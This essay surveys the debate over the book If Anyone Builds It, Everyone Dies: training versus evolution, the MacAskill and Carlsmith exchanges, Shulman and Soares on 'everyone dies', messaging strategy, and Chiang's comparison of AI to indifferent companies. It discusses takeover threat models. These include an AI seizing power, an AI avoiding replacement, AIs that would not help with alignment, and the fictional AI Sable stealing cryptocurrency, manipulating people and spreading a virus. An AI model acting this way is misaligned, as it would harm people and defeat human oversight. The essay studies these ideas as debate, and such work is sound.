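Barnett and colleagues think the comparison with evolution fails because evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns during life. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so it resembles a person's learning more than it resembles evolution. They point out that a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

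This is a good reason to expect training to have more control over an AI's aims than evolution had over ours. The example also shows a limit to that control. Medieval Christians grew up with a rule against charging interest, and some of their merchants invented contracts that earned interest under other names.

*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers a short review in which MacAskill argued that current models are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. He also suggested that a misaligned AI might be too averse to risk to try to seize power. The post responds that leaving people in charge could be the riskier choice for a cautious AI, because those people might replace it with a bolder one. It adds that a superintelligence would keep discovering options that nobody trained it to handle, so flaws that do little harm today could become fatal.

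Carlsmith grants that the worry about alien motives has "real force", but thinks it applies mainly to AIs that pursue long-term aims for the world as hard as they can, which developers don't need to build. Even human-like motives with minor flaws would be dangerous in such an AI. He is less worried about AIs of intermediate ability, which could follow instructions safely and help researchers make stronger systems safe.

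This answers the claim that a safe AI must have values like ours. The remaining disagreement is about whether such helpers would be good enough. The reply to MacAskill predicts that slightly superhuman AIs asked to solve alignment would be stumped, be confidently wrong, visibly get nowhere, or realise that helping was not in their interest. Any of these could happen, but the reply gives little evidence that one of them must.

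### Whether "everyone dies" misleads people

*IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". The book's title leaves out the condition about techniques, just as people who quote the line about atoms leave out the condition about the AI's aims. Another sympathetic review, *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the thesis but would add "probably" before "dies".

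Carl Shulman made a more serious charge in a comment on Soares's 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought the claim that everyone would almost certainly die was false, and wrote that someone who knew this but said otherwise would be using "deceptive rhetoric" to frighten people who care mostly about their families. The claim was convenient for Soares, who cares more about the long-term fate of the universe, and Shulman asked whether he had checked it as carefully as he would an inconvenient one. Shulman compared the claim to a climate activist saying that missing the latest emissions target would soon kill everyone.

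Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. His post explained only why an AI with no concern for people would kill them, and he added a sentence at the top to make this clearer. He acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that the full argument also has to show that AI would have no such concern. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. On stranger possibilities, such as aliens restoring the dead, he pointed out that people who believe in an afterlife still warn friends about lethal dangers without mentioning the afterlife.

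Shulman accepted the clarification and said his remaining objections were to the claims themselves. The clarification is a fair defence of the post, which states its condition near the beginning. It is a weaker defence of a slogan or a book title, because someone who hears that everyone will die cannot tell what Soares counts as death.

MacAskill fears that the book's message will make some people who might otherwise help give up. In a comment on the reply to his review, he recalls talking to someone who took the risk seriously and could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. This person had come to equate AI safety with stopping AI, which they thought was a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill would rather people pursued many partial measures, including ways to slow AI down, but he is unsure whether the message does more harm than good.

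MIRI's staff expect the opposite effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, they believe the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and may respond to a clear warning. Alexander notes that the moderates and MIRI both sincerely hold their views, and that each side also happens to think its own message is better public relations.

Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, and he recommends the book to ordinary readers. He mainly objects to its story of Sable, an AI that gains its abilities through an invented technique for using more chips at once. Sable later steals cryptocurrency, recruits people who believe it is their AI boyfriend, and spreads a virus that gives people cancer. Each twist gives readers another chance to decide that the story sounds crazy. Alexander prefers a duller story in which companies gradually hand over the economy to AI because it is profitable.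 Collier, in *More Was Possible*, similarly finds that some of the book's examples don't quite make sense and some of its premises are only partly explained.

The writer who replied to MacAskill told another researcher that agreeing that the companies are irresponsible and that governments should get involved mattered far more than agreeing on whether the risk is 20 to 50% or higher. The researcher answered that the book had nevertheless chosen to emphasise a much stronger claim, that superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and had failed to justify it.

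### Indifferent companies

In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought the AI sounded like a technology company, because these companies already pursue growth with little regard for the consequences. He suggested that when people in Silicon Valley try to imagine superintelligence, they imagine their own form of capitalism. On this view, talk of indifferent machines distracts people from the indifference of existing organisations.

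Others make the point about distraction without the comparison. Koçak and colleagues cite Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) for the view that people should be debating nearer dangers, such as lost jobs and misinformation. Four of Fridman's guests said the real risk from AI was that it would amplify social and economic problems such as fraud, bias and inequality. Four said fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or draws attention away from more concrete concerns.

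Alexander answers that both dangers could be real. Proving that companies or biased software do harm does not prove that a superintelligence would be safe. That is correct, but it doesn't fully answer a complaint about attention, because legislators and journalists have limited time even if every danger is real.

Chiang's comparison of AI to companies gives some support to the claim that indifference can be dangerous. If a company can ruin a river without ill will towards anyone downstream, a more powerful agent with equally narrow aims might do far more damage. It would also lack some of the restraints on a company. A company needs workers and customers, its employees can refuse orders or go to the press, and its directors breathe the same air as everyone else.

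The line about atoms does leave out the people who build the AI. "The AI does not hate you" can make the danger sound like an approaching asteroid, when it would result from decisions by particular companies. The 2025 book is much more direct about their role. Its main demand is that governments stop these companies through a treaty that would ban further progress towards superintelligence and require inspections of anyone who gathers a large number of AI chips.
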